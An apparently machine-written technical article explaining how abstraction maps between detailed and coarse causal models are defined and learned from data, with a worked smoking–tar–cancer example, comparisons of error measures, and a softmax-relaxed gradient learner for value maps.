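# Learning abstraction maps between causal models from data

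## Two causal models of one system and the map between them

A causal model describes mathematically which quantities in a system influence which others, and what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Most systems can be described by more than one causal model. A litre of gas contains around 10^22 molecules, and a physicist could in principle model the motion of each, but temperature and pressure are usually enough. A political scientist can study an election voter by voter or bloc by bloc. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse model's predictions about the effects of interventions match those of a detailed one. Whether they match depends on the abstraction map, which translates detailed states into coarse ones. Statistical physics supplies this map for a gas. In most other fields, people have had to propose one by hand, but in the past few years researchers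 have started to estimate it from data.

### Models and interventions

The usual formalism is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. An SCM has variables of interest and noise terms, which stand for everything the modeller leaves out. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise, and the noise terms have a probability distribution. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which most authors require to have no loops.

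Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, use a small example about two laboratories that study lung cancer. The first laboratory records three yes/no variables: whether a person smokes, has tar in the lungs, and develops cancer. The arrows form a chain, Smoking → Tar → Cancer. Suppose that one person in five smokes, that tar appears in 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and that cancer appears in 50% of people with tar and 10% of people without. Tar can then be written as a function of Smoking and a noise term drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with Tar = 1 when the noise is below 0.1 + 0.7 × Smoking. Cancer works the same way, with threshold 0.1 + 0.4 × Tar.

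Without interventions, this model generates a single joint distribution over the three variables, called the observational distribution. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each intervention produces an interventional distribution.

Even in a chain this simple, observing a variable and intervening on it can give different probabilities. Among people with tar, two thirds smoke (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the population smoke and have tar, while 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 have tar but do not smoke). If an experimenter put tar into everyone's lungs, do(Tar = 1), the share of smokers would stay at one fifth, because the intervention removes the arrow into Tar and tar has no effect on smoking.

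The second laboratory records only Smoking and Cancer. Averaging over tar gives the numbers its model needs:

- P(Cancer = 1) under do(Smoking = 1) is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.
- P(Cancer = 1) under do(Smoking = 0) is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14.

So the high-level model has one arrow, Smoking → Cancer, with those two probabilities and the same one fifth of smokers.

### The map as one function

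The learning methods use two descriptions of an abstraction. The older one, from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), consists of two functions. The first, tau, maps each complete low-level state to a complete high-level state. In the example, it drops the middle entry: tau(smoking, tar, cancer) = (smoking, cancer). The second, omega, maps each low-level intervention from an agreed list to a high-level intervention. In the example, it maps do(Smoking = 1) in the low-level model to do(Smoking = 1) in the high-level model, and so on.

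To compare the models, apply tau to every sample from a low-level distribution. The results have a distribution of their own, the pushforward. Under do(Smoking = 1) it looks like this:

| Low-level state (Smoking, Tar, Cancer) | Probability | High-level state (Smoking, Cancer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.02 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.18 | 1, 0 |

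The state (1, 1) has probability 0.42 and the state (1, 0) has probability 0.58, as in the high-level model under the same intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one if the probabilities match under every intervention on the list. They also require omega to reach every high-level intervention and to preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation. Without the order condition, "do nothing" at the low level could correspond to an actual intervention at the high level.

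The map is correct only if no intervention on the list touches tar. If the list included do(Tar = 1), the pushforward under that intervention would have one fifth smokers and a cancer rate of 0.5 regardless of smoking. No intervention in the two-variable model produces that distribution, because doing nothing gives a cancer rate of 0.196 and any other intervention holds Smoking or Cancer constant. Rubenstein and colleagues prove more generally that, in a model without loops, dropping variables that no listed intervention touches always gives an exact transformation. The theorem requires that the remaining noise terms be allowed to depend on each other, which matters if the dropped variable is a common cause, such as environmental stress that drives both smoking and cancer.

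Some choices of tau have no matching high-level model. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which affect heart disease in opposite directions. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, both raise total cholesterol equally, but the first makes heart disease more likely and the second makes it less likely. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease therefore has no single value. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states more generally that no high-level model can be consistent with two low-level interventions if tau merges them but they have different effects in the low-level model.

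Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformations are too easy to obtain. If the list of interventions contains only "do nothing" and the noise always takes the same value, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other, because there is only one state to match. One of their remedies is to require that a match be possible for every noise distribution. Another is to derive omega from tau instead of choosing it freely. If tau maps the low-level states compatible with an intervention to exactly the high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, omega translates the first intervention into the second. For do(Smoking = 1), tau maps the compatible states to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are exactly the high-level states with Smoking = 1, so omega translates it into the high-level do(Smoking = 1), as expected.

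Constructive abstraction is the most restrictive notion of abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's "Abstracting Causal Models", and the one they expect to be most useful in practice. The low-level variables are divided into non-overlapping groups. Each high-level variable is a function of its own group, and a leftover group contains the variables the map drops. In one example, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond alike to two campaign advertisements. The high-level model keeps each group's vote total and the winner. Interventions on the advertisements carry over directly to this model, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart in it.

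Beckers and Halpern also require consistency for every intervention that tau can translate, and the smoking map fails this requirement. Their rule translates do(Tar = 1) as "do nothing", but the cancer rate is 0.5 under do(Tar = 1) and 0.196 with no intervention. Learning methods typically keep the grouping and work with a chosen list of interventions.

### The map in three parts

The second description comes from a 2020 thesis at the University of Copenhagen by Rischel, in *The Category Theory of Causal Models*. It builds the grouping into the definition. An abstraction is now a triple, and for the two laboratories it contains:

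- the relevant variables, Smoking and Cancer;
- the variable map, which sends low-level Smoking to high-level Smoking and low-level Cancer to high-level Cancer;
- one value map per high-level variable, here 0 → 0 and 1 → 1 in both cases.

The variable map and the value maps must be surjective, so that every high-level variable and every high-level value has at least one low-level counterpart. The definition of consistency used with the triple considers only interventions on relevant variables, so it excludes interventions on Tar.

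The value maps in this example are trivial, but if the first laboratory recorded smoking as never, occasional or daily, the value map for Smoking would have to merge two of the three levels. If those two levels had different cancer risks, the same problem would arise as in the cholesterol example.

Zennaro's 2022 review of the competing definitions, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, separates a structural layer, which relates variables to variables, from a distributional layer, which relates values to values. The triple specifies both, while a bare tau specifies only values and is therefore more general. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. A valid tau exists, but no triple can express it, because mass enters both energies and the variable map must send it to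 a single high-level variable. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) prove in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* that the two frameworks are equivalent for constructive abstractions.

For learning, the practical difference is the size of the search. There are 40,824 surjective functions from the eight low-level states of the smoking model to the four high-level ones. Fixing the relevant variables and the variable map leaves only four candidates, because each of the two value maps either keeps 0 and 1 or swaps them.

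### Interventional consistency

Nothing in the triple makes it a good abstraction. As *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) puts it, any mapping is permissible so long as it is surjective. The causal content comes from a separate requirement, interventional consistency, which authors usually draw as a square:

```
Smoking (low)  --- P(Cancer | do(Smoking)) --->  Cancer (low)
      |                                               |
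  value map                                       value map
 for Smoking                                     for Cancer
      |                                               |
      v                                               v
Smoking (high) --- P(Cancer | do(Smoking)) --->  Cancer (high)
```

Two paths lead from the top left corner to the bottom right. Going across and then down means intervening in the detailed model and then abstracting the result. Going down and then across means translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model. The abstraction is consistent if both paths always end in the same distribution. In the example, both paths give a cancer probability of 0.42 for do(Smoking = 1) and 0.14 for do(Smoking = 0).

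With finitely many values, every arrow in the square is a matrix whose columns sum to 1. The top arrow has columns (0.86, 0.14) and (0.58, 0.42), for non-smokers and smokers, and each value map is a matrix of zeros and ones. Consistency is then an equation between two matrix products:

(value map for Cancer) × (top arrow) = (bottom arrow) × (value map for Smoking)

A larger model has one such square for every pair of disjoint sets of high-level variables, and in a fully consistent abstraction the two paths agree in every square. This is seldom possible with real data. If the second laboratory's model had a cancer probability of 0.20 for non-smokers, for example, the paths would end at 0.14 and 0.20. The abstraction error measures this disagreement and can be defined in several ways.

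The same equation applies to tau and omega. For every listed intervention, the pushforward of the resulting low-level distribution through tau must equal the high-level distribution under the intervention translated by omega. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) states this condition for fixed environments, meaning one particular noise distribution at each level.

### The learning problem

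Suppose the second laboratory sends over its model, but its columns contain only 0s and 1s and nobody remembers which value means "yes". The first laboratory knows which column corresponds to which variable. It has four candidate maps and can test each by following both paths for its own intervention do(Smoking = 1):

| Candidate | P(high-level Cancer = 1), intervene then abstract | P(high-level Cancer = 1), abstract then intervene |
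| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both codings | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Swap Smoking only | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Swap Cancer only | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Swap both | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Only the first candidate remains, and it also passes the test for do(Smoking = 0). This is a small but complete example of abstraction learning, which means finding the map that makes the two paths agree as closely as possible over a chosen set of interventions.

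Versions of the problem differ in what the learner has to begin with. It may have any of the following:

- the causal graphs of one or both models;
- the full models, from which it can compute any interventional distribution;
- samples in place of models, observational or interventional, and either paired (the same unit recorded at both levels) or unpaired;
- omega, which matches each low-level experiment with a high-level one;
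- part of the map, for instance the relevant variables and the variable map without the value maps.

The learning task is to find whichever parts of the abstraction are missing. In the 2023 paper by Zennaro and colleagues, where the laboratories have exchanged complete models and agreed on which variables correspond, only the value maps are missing. In other versions the whole of tau is missing, and in the hardest versions the high-level model is missing too. According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), a group of recent map-learning methods require data or distributional information from both levels.

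Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) point out in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* that if the high-level model is left open, a map that sends every variable to one variable and every value to one value is perfectly consistent, because both paths end at the same constant. Such a map is useless, so consistency alone cannot be the objective in that setting.

### What the map is for

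The two laboratories want the map so that they can pool their data. Experiments are expensive, and a consistent map lets the second laboratory use the first's records as extra data. The 2023 paper applied this idea to electric-vehicle battery manufacturing, where groups in France and the UK had each run small, costly experiments on the coating stage and modelled it differently.

A small model can also replace a slow, detailed simulator when someone only needs to know how a few aggregate quantities respond to a few policies. The replacement works if the small model is consistent with the simulator for those policies.

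The map can also help explain a large model. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that in science the low-level model usually approximates an inaccessible ground truth, whereas a trained neural network is a low-level model that researchers know exactly but still cannot interpret. A map from the network's internal states to a small causal model with meaningful variables would explain what the network computes.

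Causal representation learning has a similar aim but starts from unstructured data, such as the pixels of an image. It looks for causal variables and the relations between them, often without knowing how many variables there are. Abstraction learning, in its basic form, takes two sets of causal variables as given and looks for the map between them. Zennaro and colleagues therefore describe representation learning as a possible preliminary step that could supply the variables for an abstraction. The two tasks are harder to distinguish when the high-level variables are also unknown, but even then the low level is usually a causal system on which someone can intervene.

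## Abstraction error as a training loss

Interventional consistency is a pass-or-fail test of a given abstraction map. With real data, nearly every candidate map fails, so the test alone cannot pick the best one. Learning methods therefore measure, for each intervention, the distance between the result of intervening and then abstracting and the result of abstracting and then intervening. They combine these distances into a single loss and search for the map that minimizes it.

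### The general loss

Take an intervention i from the agreed list. Let P_i be the low-level distribution under i, and let Q_i be the high-level distribution under the matching intervention omega(i). The loss of a map tau is

```
L(tau) = Agg over i of  D( tau(P_i), Q_i )
```

Here tau(P_i) is the pushforward, and D is a discrepancy that equals zero when two distributions are identical. Agg combines the discrepancies into one number, usually their maximum or a weighted average. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) uses the average, with equal weights unless the modeller cares more about some interventions. The value-map learner that Zennaro and colleagues published the same year uses the maximum. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* also aggregates over noise distributions.

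The unknown map affects different parts of the loss in the two descriptions of an abstraction. Methods that use tau and omega are usually given omega in advance, so each Q_i is a fixed target and only the pushforward changes during training. In the triple, the value map of the intervened variable also determines the high-level intervention, so when the intervention is on Smoking, changing the value map for Smoking changes the target too.

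### The four candidate maps again

The usual discrepancy for variables with finitely many values is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions p and q is the average of KL(p, m) and KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

In the smoking example, keeping both codings makes the paths agree, so the error is zero. Swapping the values of Smoking alone compares a cancer probability of 0.42 with one of 0.14. The mixture has probability 0.28, and

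- KL(0.42, 0.28) = 0.42 ln(0.42/0.28) + 0.58 ln(0.58/0.72) ≈ 0.045
- KL(0.14, 0.28) = 0.14 ln(0.14/0.28) + 0.86 ln(0.86/0.72) ≈ 0.056

The divergence is about 0.050 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and the distance is about 0.224. The same calculation for every candidate and both interventions gives these distances:

| Candidate | do(Smoking = 1) | do(Smoking = 0) | Maximum | Average |
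| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both codings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap Smoking only | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Swap Cancer only | 0.113 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.325 |
| Swap both | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The correct map has the lowest error in every column, but the ranking of the others depends on which interventions are included and how the error is calculated. With do(Smoking = 1) as the only intervention, swapping Cancer gives a small error (0.58 against 0.42). Adding do(Smoking = 0), where the comparison is 0.86 against 0.14, gives swapping Cancer the largest maximum distance, although swapping both has a slightly larger average distance. Swapping Cancer is worse again when divergences are averaged instead of distances (0.151, against 0.111 for swapping both).

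These choices about the loss can determine which map the learner returns when no candidate is exact. They don't matter much if an exact map exists, because any sensible loss is zero at that map.

### Choosing the discrepancy

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) explains the Jensen-Shannon divergence through a guessing game. A fair coin toss decides which of two distributions produces a sample, and a player guesses the result of the toss from the sample. The divergence is the amount of information the sample carries about the toss. For probabilities of 0.42 and 0.14, it is 0.073 bits per patient, whereas a full bit would let the player guess with certainty.

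The KL divergence is simpler but asymmetric. If two binary distributions give the same outcome probabilities of 0.42 and 0.14, the divergence is 0.233 with the 0.42 distribution first and 0.185 with the order reversed. It is also infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the second.

The Wasserstein distance requires a distance between individual states. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

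The KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance behave very differently when the distributions do not overlap, which happens easily because an intervention fixes a variable at a single value. Suppose that omega translates do(Smoking = 1) into the high-level do(Smoking = 1), that the loss compares complete states, and that a candidate tau swaps the values of Smoking. Every pushforward sample then has Smoking = 0, while every high-level sample has Smoking = 1. The KL divergence is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, and is the same for a second candidate that also swaps the values of Cancer. A Wasserstein distance that counts differing entries is 1.00 for the first candidate and 1.16 for the second, so it still ranks them.

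The difference between the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance also affects gradients. Suppose that a low-level intervention fixes a quantity at 2, its high-level counterpart fixes one at 6, and the map multiplies the low-level value by an unknown number t, so the correct value is t = 3. For every other t, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move t toward 3. The Wasserstein distance is |2t − 6|, which falls steadily as t approaches 3.

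The problem is common with continuous data, because two finite sets of samples almost never share a point, even under the correct map. A learner can fit a density, such as a Gaussian, to each set or use a distance that works directly on samples. When the variables take finitely many values, the distributions usually overlap and the Jensen-Shannon distance works well. However, the value maps are then tables of zeros and ones, which have no gradient unless the learner allows fractional entries.

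Researchers disagree about whether a loss should depend on a distance between states. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, favor using a distance. With a distance, a researcher who doesn't care about errors in one variable can give that variable zero weight. Rischel and Weichwald object that choosing weights forces people to judge the importance of high-level variables they have only just invented. They add that anyone who knows the intended task well enough to choose the weights could evaluate the model on that task directly.

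The objection is strongest when the high-level variables must also be learned. If the second laboratory already has a model with variables in known units, that model often provides a reasonable distance. An information-based measure also has a drawback, because when a model predicts a single exact temperature, it counts an error of one degree as much as an error of fifty.

### Errors of composed maps

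People often simplify a model in steps, but Rischel and Weichwald show that a small KL divergence at each step does not guarantee a small one overall. In their example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room. The first step removes the effect of one air conditioner and the second removes the effect of the other. With both set to 100, the divergences are 0.22 and 0.39 for the separate steps but 1.52 for the two together. In their appendix, they construct cases in which each step has an arbitrarily small divergence but the combination has an arbitrarily large one.

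With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and their combination has an error of 0.37, which is less than the sum of 0.42. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined error never exceeds the sum for their abstraction error, which takes the maximum over interventions. A learner can therefore fit one map from a detailed model to an intermediate model and another from the intermediate model to a coarse one, then add the two errors to get an upper bound on the error of the combined map.

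For the Wasserstein distance, the bound requires that no map increase distances between states. If the second map doubles every distance, it also doubles the error from the first. Beckers and colleagues find the same effect when an exact abstraction follows an approximation of the low-level model. The final error can exceed the approximation's error by a factor that depends on how much tau increases the differences between the two low-level models' predictions.

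### Worst case or average

The maximum error over a set of interventions bounds the error of every intervention in the set. An average can be small even when one error is large: if one intervention in a hundred has an error of 0.5 and the rest have none, the average is 0.005. However, the maximum is harder to optimise by gradient descent, because its gradient comes only from the intervention with the largest error.

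Beckers and colleagues combine the two. They fix a setting of the low-level noise, intervene in the low-level model, and map the resulting state to the high level with tau. They then translate the noise setting and the intervention to the high level, run the high-level model, and measure the distance between the two high-level states. Their error averages this distance over noise settings, takes the maximum over interventions, and uses the noise translation that makes the result smallest. If this error is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and α = 0 gives the exact definition.

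This is stricter than the general loss above, because it matches individual noise settings and not just distributions. For any single intervention, the average distance is at least the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Learners with unpaired samples do not observe the noise, so they can only compare distributions.

A strict worst case can be too demanding, even after averaging over noise. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, although this could produce the same mean kinetic energy. If the allowed low-level interventions include this one, it can determine the maximum error. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that averages the error over a probability distribution on the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, and takes the maximum only over high-level interventions.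 For users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, they propose measuring the probability that the error reaches a chosen threshold.

### Collapse

A low loss does not guarantee a useful map. If the learner also chooses the high-level model, it can reach zero error by collapsing everything to a single value. Wasserstein losses have a milder form of this problem, since multiplying all high-level values by 0.1 in both the map and the model cuts the loss by a factor of ten without improving either.

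Fixing the high-level model prevents the complete version of this, but a map can still lower the loss by ignoring some high-level values. Suppose the second laboratory studied an older population and its model gives cancer probabilities of 0.70 for smokers and 0.28 for non-smokers, while the first laboratory's figures are still 0.42 and 0.14. Keeping both codings gives distances of 0.20 and 0.12, and no other one-to-one coding has a smaller maximum. A map that labels everyone a non-smoker compares both 0.42 and 0.14 with 0.28, which gives distances of 0.10 and 0.12. The maximum falls from 0.20 to 0.12 because this map never uses the high-level model's column for smokers, which fits badly.

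By definition, an abstraction's value maps must be surjective, meaning that every high-level value is used, but a learner that searches over relaxed maps has to enforce this separately. Zennaro and colleagues' 2023 learner adds a penalty for unused high-level values. When they removed the penalty in one synthetic test, the average loss fell from 0.72 to 0.68, but the average distance from the correct map rose from 3 to 5.

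Linear maps need a different safeguard. A linear map has the form tau(x) = T'x, where T' is the transpose of a matrix T with one row per low-level variable and one column per high-level variable. Setting T = 0 sends every state to zero. Requiring the columns of T to be perpendicular and of unit length rules out both this and the shrinking trick. Other methods require the map to be invertible on some part of the low-level state, so that it cannot discard that part.

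A third remedy is to penalise lost information. In the 2022 paper that raised the collapse problem, Zennaro and colleagues minimise e + λi, where e is the abstraction error, i is the information loss and λ sets the trade-off. To compute i, they map the high-level observational distribution back to the low level, splitting each high-level state's probability evenly among the low-level states that map to it. The information loss is the Jensen-Shannon distance between this reconstruction and the true low-level distribution.

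Their own example shows how hard it is to get such a term right. The low-level model contains environmental stress, smoking and cancer, with 24% smokers, while the high-level model has 80% smokers:

| Map | Abstraction error e | Information loss i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent map | 0 | 0.44 |
| Both variables' values swapped | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Everything to a single value | 0 | 0.37 |
| Consistent map, with 20% smokers in the high-level model | 0 | 0.24 |

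For any positive λ, the useless single-value map scores better than the original consistent map. Above a λ of about 1.7, the swapped map does too. The consistent map beats the single-value map only after a change to the high-level smoking rate. The term evidently measures both lost detail and a difference between populations, and interventional consistency correctly excludes the second. Zennaro and colleagues call the definition tentative.

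### Four measures of consistency and information loss

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, avoid the comparison of populations by building information loss into the square of interventions. The horizontal arrows have to run from cause to effect, but the value maps can run in either direction. This gives four pairs of paths with the same start and end:

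| Measure | One path | The other path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional consistency (IC) | low-level mechanism, up | up, high-level mechanism |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | low-level mechanism | up, high-level mechanism, down |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | high-level mechanism | down, low-level mechanism, up |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | high-level mechanism, down | down, low-level mechanism |

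"Up" means applying the value map. "Down" means applying its pseudo-inverse, which splits each high-level value's probability evenly among the low-level values that map to it. Each measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance between its two paths, and the overall error is the maximum over the chosen interventions.

Suppose the first laboratory records smoking as never, occasional or daily, with cancer probabilities of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.54. The value map merges occasional and daily, and the high-level model gives smokers a cancer probability of 0.42. IC compares 0.30 and 0.54 with 0.42, so it is about 0.09. ISIL is zero because going down divides smokers evenly between occasional and daily, and the average of 0.30 and 0.54 is 0.42.

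IIL differs from IC when the map also merges outcomes. Suppose the low-level model distinguishes early from late cancer, and most cases are early. IC could then be zero while IIL is positive, because mapping the merged outcome back to the low level would make half the cases late.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas acknowledge that the even division has no physical justification. Most smokers might smoke daily, for example. Rischel and Weichwald instead ask the modeller to state how likely each low-level implementation of a high-level intervention is. In the cholesterol example, an intervention on total cholesterol would have a small error if people only used diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, and a large error if they could use any diet.

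The IJCAI paper proves that IIL is always at least as large as IC and ISC, which are both at least as large as ISIL. A map with a small IIL is therefore small on the other three measures too, but the map that minimises IIL may not minimise IC. If the high-level model collapses to a single value, IC is zero, and by the ordering so is ISIL. IIL is still generally positive, because mapping the single value back down gives a uniform distribution, which seldom matches the low-level one.

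In their first experiment, Zennaro and colleagues tested whether the choice between IC and IIL matters in practice. They abstracted a larger lung cancer model into one with only smoking and a health index. They chose among three candidate high-level mechanisms and learned the value maps, once by minimising IC and once by minimising IIL, with 10,000 samples per distribution and ten repetitions.

One task was to classify patients by the health index in the same proportions at both levels. The map that minimised IC came close, with proportions of 0.607 and 0.600 for non-smokers and 0.797 at both levels for smokers. The proportions differed more under the map that minimised IIL, at 0.413 and 0.498 for non-smokers and 0.681 and 0.799 for smokers.

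The other task was to replace part of the low-level model with the high-level one and predict car accidents. The true probabilities were 0.679 for non-smokers and 0.766 for smokers. The IIL map led to predictions of 0.427 and 0.680, and the IC map to 0.256 and 0.341. Each loss did better on the task that matched it, though even the IIL map was off by 0.25 for non-smokers. This is one constructed scenario, so it shows that the two losses can lead to different maps but not how often they do.

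### Which interventions to include

The formal definition takes the maximum over every pair of disjoint, non-empty sets of high-level variables, one set to intervene on and one to observe. Ten variables give 57,002 such pairs. Many are redundant. In a chain X → Y → Z, for example, intervening on both X and Y has the same effect on Z as intervening on Y alone.

Other pairs make the error depend on quantities unrelated to the mechanism. In the two-variable smoking model, the complete set includes the effect of Cancer on Smoking. Cancer has no effect on Smoking, so that pair only compares the shares of smokers at the two levels. If the second laboratory's population had 40% smokers instead of 20%, the correct map would have a positive error even though smoking had the same effect in both models.

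The IJCAI paper describes three smaller sets. A causal set keeps only pairs in which the intervention can affect every observed variable. A parental set keeps only pairs in which the intervention fixes exactly the direct causes of the observed variables, so population shares no longer matter and the number of pairs is about the number of variables. A custom set contains the pairs the user cares about. Small sets can miss large errors, because errors do not add up along a causal chain as they do along a sequence of abstractions. Small errors for X → Y and Y → Z do not guarantee a small error for X → Z, so a user who needs that effect has to include it in the set.

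In a second experiment, the same paper minimised ISIL with each of the three sets and then checked the effect of environment on lung cancer. The high-level model gave cancer probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655 for three environments. Going down, through the low-level model and back up gave:

| Set used for learning | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 0.194 | 0.271 | 0.438 |
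| Parental | 0.563 | 0.730 | 0.807 |
| Custom | 0.557 | 0.730 | 0.806 |

The average gap was about 0.25 with the causal set and 0.15 with the other two. The larger set produced a compromise among many interventions that was worse for the intervention of interest.

Zennaro and colleagues offer a softer way to set priorities by letting users multiply each distance by a weight before taking the maximum. The weights could, for example, be proportional to how often experimenters have performed each intervention. In a synthetic test with their 2023 learner, they put 80% of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer. The average error for that effect fell from 0.28 to 0.25, a change smaller than the variation between runs, and the other errors barely changed.

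## Learning all value maps at once by gradient descent

Finding the value maps for the two lung cancer laboratories meant testing four candidates. Slightly larger models can have more candidates than any computer could test. The 2023 algorithm by Zennaro and colleagues avoids testing every candidate. It replaces the zeros and ones in the value maps with adjustable numbers and improves all the maps together by gradient descent.

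The 2023 algorithm finds only the value maps and needs everything else in advance, including the complete low-level model. In their 2022 paper, Zennaro and colleagues listed five other things a learner might have to find: the number of high-level variables, the number of values each can take, the high-level mechanisms, the relevant variables and the variable map. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) compares the algorithm with nine later methods. Of the ten, only the 2023 algorithm requires every item in the comparison except the map itself. It needs no experiments, because it can compute any interventional distribution from the two models.

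### Counting the candidates

The table for a value map has one row for each high-level value and one column for each low-level value, or for each combination of values if several low-level variables form one high-level variable. Every column contains exactly one 1, and every row contains at least one, because the map must be surjective. The number of tables with N rows and M columns is

```
N! × S(M, N)  =  Σ over i from 0 to N of  (−1)^(N−i) × C(N, i) × i^M
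```

Here S(M, N) is a Stirling number of the second kind, the number of ways to split M items into N non-empty groups. The factor N! is the number of ways to assign the N high-level values to those groups, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N.

With four low-level and two high-level values, the formula gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14, since two of the 16 possible assignments use only one high-level value. With four low-level and three high-level values, it gives 3⁴ − 3 × 2⁴ + 3 = 36. Any value map for one variable can be combined with any value map for another, so the counts multiply.

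Zennaro and colleagues tested the algorithm on four lung cancer scenarios, all small enough for them to find the best map by enumeration:

| Scenario | What the abstraction does | Candidates | Lowest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Drops tar | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |
| Collapsing | Merges environment and smoking | 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 | 0.13 |
| Extended | Reduces the number of smoking and tar levels | 36 × 6 × 2 = 432 | 0 |
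| V-structure | Drops genetics, merges coughing and fatigue | 2 × 2 × 14 = 56 | 0.21 |

The number of possible maps grows quickly. Their battery study needs one map from six values to three and another from 25 values to five, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible pairs. A computer that tested a billion pairs per second would need about 5,000 years to test them all.

### Squares that share maps

Each intervention the user cares about gives one square. The basic scenario has one square and the others have three. In the extended scenario, the three squares cover the effects of smoking on tar, of tar on cancer, and of smoking on cancer. The value maps for smoking, tar and cancer each appear in two of these squares, so changing a map to improve one square can make another worse.

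The matrices that Zennaro and colleagues give for this scenario show how much the squares can differ. The low-level model has four levels of smoking and three of tar:

| Smoking level | P(tar 0) | P(tar 1) | P(tar 2) | P(cancer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

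The probability of cancer is 0.3 at tar levels 0 and 1 and 0.6 at level 2, which gives the last column. The high-level model has three levels of smoking, which lead to high tar with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Its probability of cancer is 0.3 for low tar and 0.6 for high tar. An exact map merges tar levels 0 and 1, which carry the same risk of cancer, and merges smoking levels 2 and 3, which have the same effect on tar.

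Suppose a candidate map swaps smoking levels 0 and 1 but is otherwise correct. In the smoking–tar square, the swap leads to comparing a probability of 0.1 with one of 0.2, a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.10. In the smoking–cancer square, it leads to comparing 0.33 with 0.36, a distance of 0.02. A learner that used only the smoking–cancer square would gain very little by correcting the mistake.

There are three obvious ways to handle the shared maps. An independent learner solves each square separately, which produces two versions of each map in this scenario, and then combines them. The learner that Zennaro and colleagues tested takes each column of the final map from whichever version has the largest entry in that column. The size of the entry doesn't indicate how well the square could distinguish between the candidates, so a wrong column from the smoking–cancer square can end up in the final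 map.

A sequential learner takes the squares in random order and freezes each map after learning it. It skips any square whose maps are already frozen. If it begins with smoking and cancer, it fixes both maps using the weakest evidence, and can then only adjust the tar map to fit them. The joint learner proposed by Zennaro and colleagues keeps a single version of each map and uses all the squares throughout training.

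### From zeros and ones to adjustable weights

Because a table of zeros and ones has no gradient, the joint learner stores a matrix W of unrestricted real numbers for each value map, with random starting values. It converts W into a table V of numbers between 0 and 1 by applying a softmax to each column:

```
V[i, j] = exp(W[i, j] / T) / Σ over k of exp(W[k, j] / T)
```

The entries in each column of V add up to 1, so V[i, j] can be read as the probability that low-level value j maps to high-level value i. The temperature T controls how close the entries are to 0 or 1. If a column of W contains 0.5 and 0.2, the softmax gives 0.57 and 0.43 at T = 1, but 0.95 and 0.05 at T = 0.1.

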